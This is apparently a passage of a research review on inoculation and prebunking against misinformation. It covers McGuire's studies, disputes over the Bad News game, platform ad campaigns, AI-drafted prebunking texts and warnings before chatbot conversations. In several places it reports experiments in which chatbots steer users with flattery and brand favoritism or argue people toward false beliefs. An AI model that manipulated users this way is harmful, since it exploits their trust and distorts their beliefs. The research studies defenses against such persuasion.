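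The two experiments on new objections disagree. Papageorgis and McGuire found that inoculated students resisted new objections almost as well as those they had seen answered. In McGuire's follow-up, the refutational defense didn't help against new objections, leaving belief at 9.96 compared with 9.94 for no defense. McGuire thought time explained the difference. The earlier studies had left days between the defense and the attack, and he suggested that students used that time to think of reasons for a belief they had never needed to defend. The last row of the table fits this explanation, because students who also received ready-made reasons did resist new objections. But he didn't vary the delay in the follow-up, so his explanation was a guess.

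This disagreement matters for rumor control because rumors change as people retell them. If inoculation protects people only against objections they have seen answered, whoever designs it has to predict the rumor quite precisely.

### Threat and answered counterarguments

Researchers now describe an inoculation as having two parts. The first is threat, the realization that someone may attack a belief and that the belief could give way, which motivates people to prepare a defense. The sentence about "misguided attacks" created this threat in McGuire's essays, and a modern message may warn people outright. The second part is a set of weakened arguments against the belief, with answers to them. These give people material to use and an example of how to argue back.

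In *Sixty Years Later* (2023), Fransen, Mollen and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 679 Dutch students, using one belief about antibiotics and one about investing in education. Two to seven days after the treatment, the students read attacks on these beliefs. Belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.40 among those who had read supportive essays and 2.22 among those who had read nothing. Inoculation reduced the drop by 0.82 points compared with no treatment, a Cohen's d of about 0.4.

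This is good confirmation, although the effect is smaller than in 1961. About a quarter of the advantage may come from inoculated students' slightly lower initial belief, perhaps because they had just read objections to it. For the belief about antibiotics on its own, inoculation was not reliably better than no treatment.

The Dutch researchers also had trouble finding truisms. They wanted beliefs that students rated at 13 or more, but in a pilot test the average ratings of the original ones ranged from 6.25 to 11.73. In the main experiment, the researchers didn't invite 188 students to the second session because they had rated at least one of the two beliefs below 10.

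Excluding them was reasonable in a test of McGuire's theory, but it also shows how little the theory covers. Everyone in these experiments began by agreeing with the belief that the researchers wanted to protect. A white Southern employer in 1942 who resented Eleanor Roosevelt and suspected that the cook had joined an "Eleanor Club" didn't hold the belief that would need protecting, which was that no such clubs existed. McGuire's results show that a few paragraphs can help people keep a true belief, but not that they can protect people against a falsehood that fits what they already believe.

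McGuire warned against generalizing his results. He expected people with openly controversial beliefs to be more interested in supporting arguments and possibly to avoid refutational essays, which would remind them of the other side's case. He also thought it risky to assume that his defenses would work when the attack came from friends and peers, as most rumors do, rather than from an authoritative essay.

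Two later studies indicate that McGuire was probably too cautious about controversial issues. Szybillo and Heslin (1973), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, tested inoculation on a controversial marketing issue and found that every defense produced some resistance and that refutation worked better than direct support. Quereshi and Strauss (1980), in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, reported that people became more resistant after having to defend a disputed belief in a group. But helping people defend their side of a dispute is different from persuading them to give up a falsehood they like.

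### Claims, techniques and games

The modern version comes in two forms, which *When Truth Misleads* (2026) calls issue-specific and technique-based. Issue-specific inoculation rebuts a particular false claim before people hear it. In 1942, an issue-specific message might have warned employers that they would soon hear about Eleanor Clubs and explained why the story was false. Technique-based inoculation teaches people to recognize the methods of misleading messages, such as scapegoating, fake experts, false choices and frightening language. A technique-based lesson might have shown employers several stories that blamed a disliked group for a labor shortage and let them notice the pattern.

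Issue-specific inoculation requires someone to spot a rumor early and write a good answer before most people hear it. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) describes this dependence on slow human expertise as the main bottleneck and proposes using language models to help draft the messages. Technique-based inoculation avoids the problem because one lesson about scapegoating might apply to thousands of stories, but it doesn't teach people whether any particular story is false.

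Fransen and colleagues think that technique-based training leaves out a crucial step, which is strengthening the belief itself. McGuire's essays did this by giving people reasons for a belief about a particular subject. Lessons about manipulation only help people recognize a suspicious message, and a message can still influence people who recognize it as suspicious.

The best-known example of technique-based inoculation is Bad News, an online game in which players learn the tricks of misinformation by producing it. Another game, Go Viral!, covers fake experts and emotionally charged language. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) reports that many studies have found benefits from such games, including more confidence in detecting misinformation and less willingness to share it. In a typical test, people rate the reliability of several tweets before and after playing. Players of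 Bad News rated misleading tweets as less reliable after the game, but this result alone doesn't show whether their ratings of accurate tweets also changed.

### Better discernment or more suspicion

Suppose that a person reads 100 true and 100 false claims and decides which to accept. These invented figures show what two kinds of training might do:

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct judgments out of 200 |
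|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 70 | 40 | 130 |
| Training that improves discernment | 77 | 32 | 145 |
| Training that only adds suspicion | 54 | 25 | 129 |

The training that adds suspicion does not improve overall judgment, because it prevents 15 mistakes about false claims but leads the person to reject 16 more true ones. In a study that used only false claims, it would still look better than the other training, which prevents 8 mistakes.

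Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates the two effects. It assumes that true claims feel truer on average than false ones, though with plenty of overlap, and that people accept any claim that feels truer than some cutoff. Better discernment widens the gap between how true and false claims feel. Suspicion only raises the cutoff. Researchers calculate

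d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of true claims that a person accepts and F the share of false ones. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discernment, and a higher c means more suspicion.

Without training, d′ is 0.52 − (−0.25), or about 0.8, and c is about −0.1. The training that improves discernment raises d′ to 1.2 and leaves c at −0.1. The training that only adds suspicion leaves d′ at 0.8 and raises c to 0.3.

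In this example, suspicion leads to 16 fewer correct judgments for every 100 true claims and 15 more for every 100 false ones, so it helps when more than about half of the claims a person meets are false. In the British experiments on persuasive chatbots, a fact-checking model rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. If 81 of 100 claims were true, the added suspicion would reduce correct judgments from 68 to 58.

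Most of the early research could not distinguish between the two kinds of training. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a meta-analysis, combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants. Thirty-one of the studies measured how credible people found misinformation, but only 12 measured how well they distinguished it from real information. In 35 of the 42, researchers measured the effect immediately after the training, but the effect fades with time unless people get reminders. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*.

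### The dispute over Bad News

In 2023 Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed data from five published experiments on inoculation games (*Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*). They treated each point on the rating scale as a cutoff and plotted the share of true items rated above it against the share of false ones. Someone who has only become more suspicious moves along the same curve, while someone with better discernment moves to a higher one. They found that the games mostly made people more suspicious.

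They also used some data that the original researchers had left out. According to *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, participants in a Bad News study by Basol and colleagues rated three true tweets, but the published report didn't include those ratings.

*Re-examining the bad news game* reports the size of the effects. In Basol and colleagues' study of 198 people, players became more suspicious (d = 0.47), but their discernment improved by only 0.09, which could easily be chance. In the largest data set, from more than 14,000 people who played online, discernment improved by 0.17 and suspicion rose by 0.40. That study had no control group, so we don't know how much people's ratings would have changed if they had taken the test twice without playing.

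Two independent tests then supported the critics. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* collected new data and again found more suspicion and little or no gain in discernment. *Re-examining the bad news game* tested Indian headlines and found no evidence that players were any better at telling true ones from false ones. *Mixed News* also suggests that players may not have found the tweets less true, but may only have used the rating scale more strictly.

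The proponents of inoculation replied with much more data. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) used the critics' framework to reanalyze 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that games and videos both consistently improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious in general.

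This is the strongest evidence for inoculation, and it makes the general claim that inoculation only breeds cynicism hard to defend. But it isn't independent, because Sander van der Linden, one of its authors, helped carry out the original research on Bad News, and Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes the 33 experiments as the proponents' own.

Both sides may be right about what they tested. The meta-analysis covers many videos and games, while the critics' doubts are mostly about one game. An experiment with 198 people can also easily miss a real but small improvement. The test materials may matter even more. If the unreliable items all use a trick that the training has just explained, and the reliable ones don't, anyone who learns to see the trick will score well, but real rumors don't divide so neatly. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*,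 van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) themselves describe the benefit in the meta-analysis as better "manipulation discernment" and mention truth discernment separately.

### Spotting manipulation without judging truth better

Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2024) ran five studies with 7,286 participants for *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, which *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) summarizes. Inoculation against emotional manipulation made people better at recognizing it, but did not make them better at telling true claims from false ones unless they also received an accuracy prompt, which directs attention to whether a claim is accurate.

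The result makes sense because a frightening report can be true. Someone who had learned to distrust frightening news might have rejected an accurate report of the damage at Pearl Harbor and believed a calm falsehood. Van der Linden and colleagues accept part of this point, writing that emotional content isn't necessarily misleading and that identifying a technique is only the first step in resisting it.

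The accuracy prompt may help because it gives people a reason to use what they have learned. Once they notice that a headline is meant to scare them, it is useful to ask whether it is true. If this explanation is right, a lesson on manipulation should always end with that question, which takes almost no effort to add. In the studies, though, the prompt came from researchers, and a person who hears a rumor from a neighbor gets no such prompt.

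Inoculation may also change what people choose to read without changing what they believe. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, tested it against messages from dubious experts in a preregistered experiment, committing to their analysis in advance. Inoculated people were less inclined to choose news from unreliable sources, but the inoculation failed to neutralize the misinformation. Avoiding unreliable sources has some value, but it offers little protection against a story heard from a friend.

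### People who already favor the falsehood

Inoculation can help after an attack as well as before one. In half of McGuire's conditions, students read the defense after the attack, and it restored their belief about as well as an earlier defense would have protected it. Researchers now call this therapeutic inoculation. But McGuire's students had only minutes earlier lost confidence in a truism that they had presumably believed for years. Restoring that belief was much easier than changing the mind of someone who has resented a group for years.

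The clearest evidence on partisans comes from a 2022 experiment by Carey and colleagues. A text about CISA's election safeguards, with a warning about misleading claims, raised Republicans' acceptance of Joe Biden's victory by 6 percentage points. It therefore changed the answer of about one in eleven of the Republicans who would otherwise not have accepted the result. The effect is modest, but it shows that prebunking can influence people who favor the falsehood.

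Inoculation may not have been what moved them, though, since in the team's later American experiment the text worked only without its warning. The threat in that warning, which McGuire considered essential, may have made the text less effective. Perhaps people who believe an election was stolen already think that someone is misleading them, and hear a warning from officials as another attempt to do so.

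*When Truth Misleads* similarly argues that an inoculation suited to people who trust scientific institutions may fail, or even backfire, with people who distrust them. The paper doesn't test this conjecture. Research on corrections has rarely found backfire, so such an inoculation seems much more likely to fail than to backfire.

*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested an inoculation that encouraged people to think about accuracy. It made them slightly better at judging false statements that supported delaying climate action (by 0.11 standard deviations), but it didn't help with true statements or with false statements that supported climate action. These results came from an exploratory analysis, and they don't show whether people who opposed climate action were among those who improved.

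Research on vaccines suggests why general training might miss the people who matter most. Nahon and colleagues measured how much more readily people accepted statements against COVID-19 vaccines than statements in favor of them. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* reports that this bias predicted susceptibility to misinformation better than discernment did. Someone who rejects every favorable statement about vaccines and accepts every unfavorable one could come away from a game about fake experts with a new reason to reject the favorable statements, because nothing in the training makes them apply it equally to both sides.

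Average discernment can therefore improve even if people get no better at judging the claims they most want to believe. To check for this, researchers would need to ask participants for their views first, then report discernment separately for claims that fit those views and claims that don't.

### Inoculation against an AI's arguments

The games used for technique-based inoculation teach people to notice methods such as scapegoating and frightening language, but chatbots in the British experiments persuaded largely by supplying many facts. Someone trained by the games would find little to object to in a polite chatbot that does this. Technique-based inoculation may still suit AI persuasion, because a language model can produce endless claims but uses a limited number of methods. A more useful lesson would be that a long list of facts can contain errors or leave out context, and that neither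 is easy to notice.

Issue-specific inoculation has a different problem, because a chatbot will probably raise objections that no essay has answered. In McGuire's follow-up, the refutational defense did nothing against new objections when the attack came immediately. With his combined defense, beliefs fell 1.2 points after new objections, compared with 2.5 points with no defense. This suggests that a vaccine campaign that expects people to discuss the subject with a chatbot should give the positive case for the vaccine as well as answers to common rumors, some days in advance. However, McGuire's attack was a single essay, whereas a chatbot can reply when the reader uses one of the prepared answers.

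AI can also inoculate people against misinformation. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, built a chatbot that debates people so they can practice answering arguments against a true health claim. They used McGuire's 15-point scale to compare it with reading about the subject and with the traditional exercise of researching and writing a refutation. Sixty-five people tried the different methods and then read a persuasive false article. The chatbot produced more resistance than reading or writing did, after the researchers adjusted for each person's initial susceptibility.

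Practicing against an opponent who answers back is more like arguing with an AI than a 600-word essay is. But the attack was a false article with no back-and-forth, and it came straight after the training. The study was also small, and the researchers assumed, as McGuire had, that participants agreed with the true claim from the start.

In a first test of prebunking against a chatbot that steers people, Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with an AI that used manipulative tactics such as flattery and favoring particular brands. People briefed on these tactics beforehand were not significantly less likely to follow the AI's recommendations than people given no warning. With only about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, and it tested recommendations, not false beliefs. Warnings that appeared during the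 conversation worked better, provided they didn't require a written response.

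## Prebunking campaigns on whole populations

Most laboratory experiments on inoculation pay people to read an essay or play a game, but a campaign has to reach people who came to watch something else and can skip the lesson. Designers have therefore cut the lesson to a minute or two, and lately to about 20 seconds. They can usually ask each viewer only one question afterwards.

### How a campaign runs

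The best-known campaigns have taught viewers to recognize a manipulation technique, such as scapegoating, because nobody can tell months ahead which false stories will be circulating when the video runs. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped design or pay for all the campaigns described here except one-off experiments on election rumors, and it usually worked with psychologists from Cambridge University.

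The videos follow a short version of McGuire's method. They warn viewers, explain the trick and show a harmless example. One video illustrated incoherent arguments with the cartoon *Family Guy*, because a real political example might have looked partisan.

The organizers then buy advertising space from a platform, choosing the audience by age, country or viewing habits. To test the video, they borrow a tool that advertisers use to check whether people remember a brand. The platform shows a one-question poll to some people who saw the video and to similar people who didn't, and the organizers compare the percentage of correct answers in each group. With one question, they can find out whether viewers recognize a technique in a headline, but not whether the same viewers believe a rumor. Platforms also rarely reveal what viewers watch or share afterward.

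### Naming the trick on YouTube

For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five videos of about 90 seconds each explaining manipulation techniques. In six randomized experiments with 6,464 Americans, the videos generally made people better at recognizing the techniques and at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones.

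The researchers then ran two of the videos, one about emotional language and one about false choices, as YouTube ads aimed at American adults who had recently watched political or news videos. The ads reached about 5.4 million people in 15 days, and about 967,000 watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube asked some of these viewers which technique a headline contained. One headline contained the claim that caffeine either keeps you awake for four hours or does nothing.

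Viewers were right about 5 percentage points more often than people who had not seen a video. That is an effect of 0.09 on Cohen's h, which compares two percentages much as d compares two averages. It fell slightly short of 0.10, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. At 5 cents a view, each additional correct answer cost about a dollar.

Even this modest gain may be an overestimate. People could skip the ads, so everyone in the viewing group had chosen to keep watching, while the comparison group included people who would have skipped. People who choose to watch a lesson on false choices may already be better at spotting them. Only about 4 percent of the viewers who were shown the question answered it. Every headline contained a manipulation, so viewers who had only become more suspicious would also have scored better. Viewers typically answered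 18 hours after the video, and the researchers had no data on what people believed or shared.

### The 2024 European elections

Jigsaw ran a much larger campaign with Moonshot, an organization that works against online harms, before the European Parliament elections of June 2024. According to TIME, the plan was to show short ads on YouTube and Meta's platforms in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Poland, followed by a quiz. The videos covered scapegoating, decontextualization (removing the context that gives a fact or picture its meaning) and discrediting (attacking the person instead of the argument).

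*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the campaign reached more than 120 million YouTube users. YouTube's polls showed an average improvement of 1.53 percent. The researchers, some of whom work for Jigsaw or Moonshot, equate this with about 9 percent in a laboratory, but the smaller figure is the effect measured in the campaign. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* reports that more than a million people visited a prebunking webpage, less than 1 percent of the number the ads reached.

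Three months after the elections, the researchers surveyed nearly 20,000 people aged 45 and over in 12 countries. They randomly assigned each person to watch one of the campaign's videos or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career. This was a better test than the poll because participants couldn't skip the video and then judged ordinary posts as well as manipulative ones. For example, some saw a post blaming teenagers' online shopping addiction for the failure of local businesses, and others saw a plain statistic about shopping addiction.

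Participants had to name the technique in each post or say there was none. The table shows how each video changed the share of correct answers, in standard deviations.

| Video | Manipulative posts | Ordinary posts |
|---|---|---|
| Scapegoating, 50 seconds | +0.36 | −0.20 |
| Scapegoating, 20 seconds | +0.21 | −0.19 |
| Decontextualization, 50 seconds | +0.32 | −0.19 |
| Decontextualization, 20 seconds | +0.28 | −0.24 |
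| Discrediting, 50 seconds | +0.21 | −0.13 |
| Discrediting, 20 seconds | +0.10 | −0.09 |

All six videos helped people identify manipulation but also led them to see it where there was none. The 50-second scapegoating video raised the share of scapegoating posts that people labeled correctly by roughly 14 percentage points, and lowered the share of ordinary posts they labeled correctly by roughly 8 points. The 20-second version raised the first share by 8 points and lowered the second by 7, so the two effects almost cancel out.

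Biddlestone and colleagues nevertheless report that every video improved "technique discernment". They calculated this score by subtracting the percentage of correct answers on ordinary posts from the percentage on manipulative ones. Someone who answered everything correctly would score 0 (100 minus 100), and someone who called every post scapegoating would score 100. Because mistakes about ordinary posts raise the score, a higher score doesn't mean people got better at telling the two kinds apart.

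Participants' ratings of how manipulative each post was are better evidence. After the 50-second videos, people rated manipulative posts as more manipulative and ordinary posts about the same as before. The effect was tiny (d = 0.08 to 0.12). Without a video, the gap between ratings of scapegoating posts and ordinary ones was 0.63 on a seven-point scale, and the scapegoating video widened it by roughly 0.16. Of the 20-second videos, only the one on discrediting reliably widened the gap. The researchers suggest that 20-second videos may suit paid campaigns best because YouTube can run them as unskippable ads, but the evidence for them is weaker than for the 50-second videos.

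Most wedge rumors use scapegoating, but that video widened the gap in ratings only among people with moderate or high political tolerance, who agreed, for example, that political opponents deserve the same rights as they do. The least tolerant participants, who are probably among the most receptive to wedge rumors, showed no reliable gain. The video also made people slightly more willing to share scapegoating posts, apparently because it made them more willing to share anything. The surveys didn't measure belief in any rumor, and they asked about voting only as background.

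### A 21-point gain on Instagram

The most impressive field result comes from a campaign on Instagram. In February 2025, van der Linden and colleagues showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. The video warned about fearmongering and gave an invented headline linking yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer". One to ten days later, a poll showed users another invented headline and asked them to choose the technique it used from two options. Of those who had watched the video, 59.6 percent answered correctly, compared with 38.2 percent of a control group.

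Instagram doesn't let advertisers assign users at random, so the researchers assigned them by birth month. Users born in April, July or October were the control group and did not see the video. This would have been a reasonable substitute for random assignment if the researchers had compared everyone in the two groups. But among users shown the video, they polled only the 45,285 who had watched at least half of it, about 12 percent. They had no way to identify the 12 percent of the control group who would have done the same.

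The response rates suggest that the two groups differed. Fewer than one in 100 viewers answered the poll, compared with about one in 300 people in the control group. Each group supplied only 403 answers. If the 21-point gain were entirely real and people who scrolled past learned nothing, the average gain among everyone the ad reached would be about 2.6 points, much closer to the European figure.

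The control group also did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Perhaps the wrong option seemed to describe the headline too. If so, the video may mainly have taught viewers which label counted as correct, which is different from making them harder to frighten.

In July 2025, the researchers polled the same audiences again and found a gap of 22 points. They suggest the gap lasted because a lesson about a single technique is easy to remember. However, only 244 viewers answered, and they were probably not the same people as before. A difference between the groups that had nothing to do with the video would also have lasted five months. So the follow-up can't show whether the video worked. Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, including that they didn't measure whether people found the headline credible. Google paid for the study.

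### Sharing on X

A campaign that reduced the spread of rumors would be more useful than one that improved quiz scores. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, looked for such a reduction on X, then called Twitter. They listed followers of accounts that had posted misinformation, then bought ads to show them either a 30-second video on emotional manipulation or a control video about how children learn.

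They found no meaningful effect on what people posted or reposted. In the pilot study, both groups linked to unreliable sites in 0.47 percent of their posts with links.

This is weak evidence that the video failed, because few people on the list saw it. X aimed only about 30 percent of the ads at the listed accounts and the rest at accounts it considered similar. About a quarter of the people it targeted watched, so at most 7.5 percent of the list saw the video. Even if the video had persuaded every viewer to post a tenth fewer unreliable links, the group's total would have fallen by about 300 out of 39,000, too few to distinguish from chance.

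The researchers also showed that such data can easily mislead. They got statistically significant effects in opposite directions when they compared the groups over different periods, from one hour to several days. A field study that reports a result for only one period deserves suspicion unless the researchers chose that period in advance.

Even perfect data might have shown little change. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite research suggesting that most people who share misinformation do so from partisan motives or habit, and few do so by mistake. A video that helps people notice manipulation can mostly help those few. Someone who spreads a rumor because it damages a group they dislike may recognize the manipulation and share the rumor anyway.

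### How protection fades and what restores it

A prebunking video helps only if its effect lasts until the viewer meets a rumor. In five experiments with more than 11,000 people, Maertens and colleagues tested inoculation through texts, videos and games and questioned participants again over the following weeks. Texts and videos could still protect people a month later, while protection from games faded faster. However, an earlier study found that the effect of the emotional-manipulation video used on X faded within 48 hours.

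Protection seems to fade mainly because people forget the lesson. How well they remember it is a leading predictor of how long protection lasts, and motivated people remember it better. Boosters that refreshed people's memory strengthened protection that had started to fade. This suggests that a reminder should explain the trick again, because a general warning about manipulators would not refresh the part people forget. Protection also lasts longer after lessons on a single technique than after broad ones, so a campaign has to choose between teaching more and having people remember it longer.

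Boosters are cheap to deliver online. The Instagram video cost $8.25 for every thousand times it appeared on a screen, so showing it once more to the 45,285 people who had watched half of it would cost about $370. But the 88 percent who scrolled past it the first time would remain unprotected.

### Prebunking written by AI

Campaigns that target specific claims need a new message for each rumor. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* reports an attempt to have a language model write these messages. In August 2024, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a Breitbart article promoting claims of voter fraud, along with facts from CISA's rumor page, and asked for a text that would inoculate readers. They revised their instructions until the result needed no editing. They then used the same instructions, without further review, for four other rumors about the coming presidential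 election.

In the experiment, 4,293 registered American voters read either one of these texts or an AI-written article about remote work. All of them then read a Breitbart article promoting the rumor and rated their belief in it from 0 to 10. Belief rose from 4.89 to 5.32 in the control group and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among people who had read the prebunking text. The text therefore prevented nearly all the harm the article would have done but barely reduced the belief people already held.

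The prebunking text protected voters of every party. Democrats began with little belief in the rumors, and the Breitbart articles moved them furthest. Belief rose by 0.70 points among Democrats in the control group, compared with 0.15 among those who had read the prebunking text. Two weeks after the survey began, when 3,520 people took part again, the effect on belief was smaller but still detectable. The text had also raised confidence in the national vote count by about 0.2 points, but that gain had disappeared by then.

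The researchers found no sign that texts with human review worked better than purely AI-written ones. The comparison is weak because they reviewed only the text on voter fraud, so differences between the rumors could hide a difference in quality. The four unreviewed texts still did well enough to show that one set of instructions can work for several rumors.

In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) then tested whether a conversation works better than an article. The study ran from October 24 to November 4, 2024, just before the presidential election, with 5,432 registered voters. Nine in ten talked with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and the rest read an article. The chatbot followed a script, bringing up two rumors about either non-citizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls, giving the facts and answering questions. A control group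 chatted or read about voting plans and the voting rights of people with felony convictions. Everyone then read two published articles that promoted the rumors.

The table gives the effect of prebunking compared with the control group, on scales from 0 to 10. Asterisks mark differences that could be due to chance. The second survey covered 4,385 of the same people and ran from November 11 to 15, after Donald Trump had won.

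| | Belief in the rumors before | Effect on belief, immediately | Effect on belief, after the election | Effect on confidence in the national count, immediately | Effect on confidence, after the election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.7 | −0.32 | −0.20 | +0.16 | +0.08* |
| Democrats | 2.5 | −0.29 | −0.07* | +0.11* | +0.09* |
| Independents | 4.4 | −0.30 | −0.35 | +0.14* | +0.07* |
| Republicans | 7.0 | −0.31 | −0.19* | +0.25 | +0.06* |

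Prebunking lowered belief in the rumor as much among Republicans as among anyone else, which is encouraging because many of them were inclined to believe it. But the effect was small compared with the initial 4.5-point gap between Republicans and Democrats. AI dialogues that answer a believer's own reasons have lowered belief by about 20 percent, while this scripted conversation lowered it by about 7 percent. More than a third of that 7 percent reduction had faded by the second survey, so a campaign would need to run close to election day or repeat the message.

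After Trump's victory, Republicans' confidence in the national count rose by roughly a point relative to other voters', several times the effect of the prebunking. Researchers call this the winner effect. When people say an election is unreliable, they may partly mean that they expect to lose.

Articles and chatbot conversations reduced belief in the rumors by about the same amount. With only 624 people assigned to articles, half of them in the control group, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. Until a larger test finds a difference, articles are the better choice for most campaigns, since they cost less and don't require anyone to agree to a conversation. Neither experiment measured whether people shared the rumors or voted.

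### Arguments that nobody prepared for

Each of these tests used a fixed headline, set of posts or published article. In the August 2024 experiment, Claude had read the article it was preparing people for, so the protection was closely fitted to the attack. That is realistic when a rumor is already in print, but not when a chatbot tries to persuade someone in private.

Linegar and colleagues found some evidence that protection spreads. People whose prebunking covered one topic, such as non-citizens voting, also became less inclined to believe rumors it had not covered, by 0.48 points immediately and 0.44 points after the election. This suggests that the prebunking changed people's general view of elections, which could help them resist unfamiliar arguments. But participants read articles promoting rumors only on their assigned topic, so the study did not test whether they would resist new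 arguments for the other rumors.

Of the videos, the European one on decontextualization comes closest to preparing people for a chatbot that misleads by leaving out context. But its test posts were cruder, such as a photograph of a peaceful crowd under a headline about a violent protest. People could see the contradiction in the post itself, but they would have no such clue when a chatbot leaves out a fact.

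The attacks in these experiments were also weak. The articles raised belief in the control groups by 0.2 to 0.4 points out of 10. The AI models that argued for conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiments raised belief by the equivalent of 1.2 to 2.3 points. Those experiments tested uncertain people, who were probably easier to persuade than the average voter. Even so, a message that cancels the effect of an article might offset only a small part of the effect of a conversation.

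In the small trip-planning experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, a briefing made no reliable difference. That experiment came closer to a direct test because the AI chose its own words, but it didn't involve false claims. Researchers could combine the two lines of research fairly easily by giving half of a sample Linegar's prebunking on voter rolls, having a chatbot argue to everyone that dead people's votes had swung an election, and comparing belief a week later. They could also give some people a lesson on decontextualization to learn whether facts about the claim or knowledge of the technique holds up better against arguments written on the spot.

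Facts may do better because readers who know them can use them to judge new stories. A chatbot can invent endless evidence of dead people voting, but any such fraud would have to get past the same few procedures, such as how officials remove names from the rolls. This works only for accusations that recur, and someone has to keep the facts up to date. According to Caltech, the team has released a public demonstration of its drafting tool and is developing chatbots with state officials, based on each state's laws. The CISA page that supplied the facts for the 2024 texts is no longer online.

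## Warning people that an AI is trying to persuade them

Prebunking a rumor requires knowing roughly what it will claim. A chatbot can make up new arguments mid-conversation, but its operator's aim stays the same, so warning people about that aim might protect them against arguments that nobody predicted. Psychologists call this a forewarning. It supplies the first part of an inoculation, the threat, and leaves people to work out the counterarguments themselves.

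### Why knowing the intent creates resistance

The usual explanation of how such warnings affect people is the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. When people recognize an attempt to persuade them, they become more critical of the message and the motives behind it. A telephone caller who is oddly friendly to a stranger, for example, puts the listener on guard before the sales pitch begins. The model also implies that a disclosure does little if people already know what it reveals.

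Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined decades of experiments in two meta-analyses. In one set of 17 studies, people who were warned that they were about to receive an argument against their views were less persuaded by it than people who received the same argument without a warning (d = −0.38). If opinions follow a bell curve, about 65 percent of the warned group would end up further from the speaker's position than the average unwarned person. In seven studies that included a group that received neither the warning nor the argument, warned people still ended up closer to the speaker's position than that group did, so the warning didn't fully cancel the argument's effect.

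In the other 20 studies, researchers measured opinions after the warning but before the argument. People had already moved toward the position they expected to hear (d = 0.37). They moved furthest when they expected an expert, and the shift disappeared when researchers told them the argument was canceled. Wood and Quinn think people shifted early so that they wouldn't feel gullible later. This gives some support to the Office of War Information's caution against exaggerating the enemy's cleverness. A campaign that described AI as irresistible might produce a similar shift, although the shift in these studies was temporary.

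Resisting persuasion seems to require thought. When researchers distracted people between the warning and the argument, the warning had no reliable effect. Six experiments varied how soon a topic would affect people, for instance by telling students that a new exam requirement would start immediately or in several years. Warnings had a large effect when the topic would affect people soon (d = −0.92) and none when it wouldn't (d = −0.01). Warnings that mentioned only an intent to persuade worked about as well as those that also gave the topic and the speaker's position.

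Wood and Quinn therefore doubted that people resist mainly because they resent pressure (reactance). If they did, warnings about intent should have worked best. The evidence fits better with the idea that a warning prompts people to think of reasons for what they already believe. As with inoculation, those reasons can defend a false belief as easily as a true one. They also give little protection against a falsehood that fits the hearer's beliefs, because the hearer has no opposing view to defend. In four studies, warning people of an argument for their own side had no reliable effect, though these studies measured opinions before people received the argument.

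### A paragraph before the conversation

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning on 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a chatbot, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident and still be wrong, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue, while others read no warning. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as whether illegal immigration increases crime. When participants held a clear view, the chatbot always argued against it.

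Across both experiments, the warnings cut the change in opinion by 48 percent, with a margin of error from 37 to 60 percent. The second experiment also included a group that read the same paragraph plus a statement of which side the chatbot would argue for. The general warning reduced the change by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A school or newspaper could therefore give the general warning without knowing which side an operator had told its chatbot to argue for.

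The warning didn't seem to make people distrust AI in general. Trust in generative AI was 0.8 points lower on a 100-point scale in the warned groups. That difference was not statistically significant, and the true difference is unlikely to be larger than about 2.4 points.

The 48 percent is less certain than its margin of error suggests. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each combination of warning and issue (or, in the first experiment, style of argument) and then averaged the percentages. They also averaged the reductions in points and got 2.1. The shift without a warning varied greatly between issues and averaged 8.4 points, so dividing one average by the other would give a reduction of only about a quarter. But the percentage may also understate the protection, because some people with extreme opinions probably moved toward the middle for reasons unrelated to the chatbot,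 which a warning couldn't prevent. A second team, using a different model in another country, also found a reduction of about half, which makes the larger figure more believable.

### Disclosing the instructions

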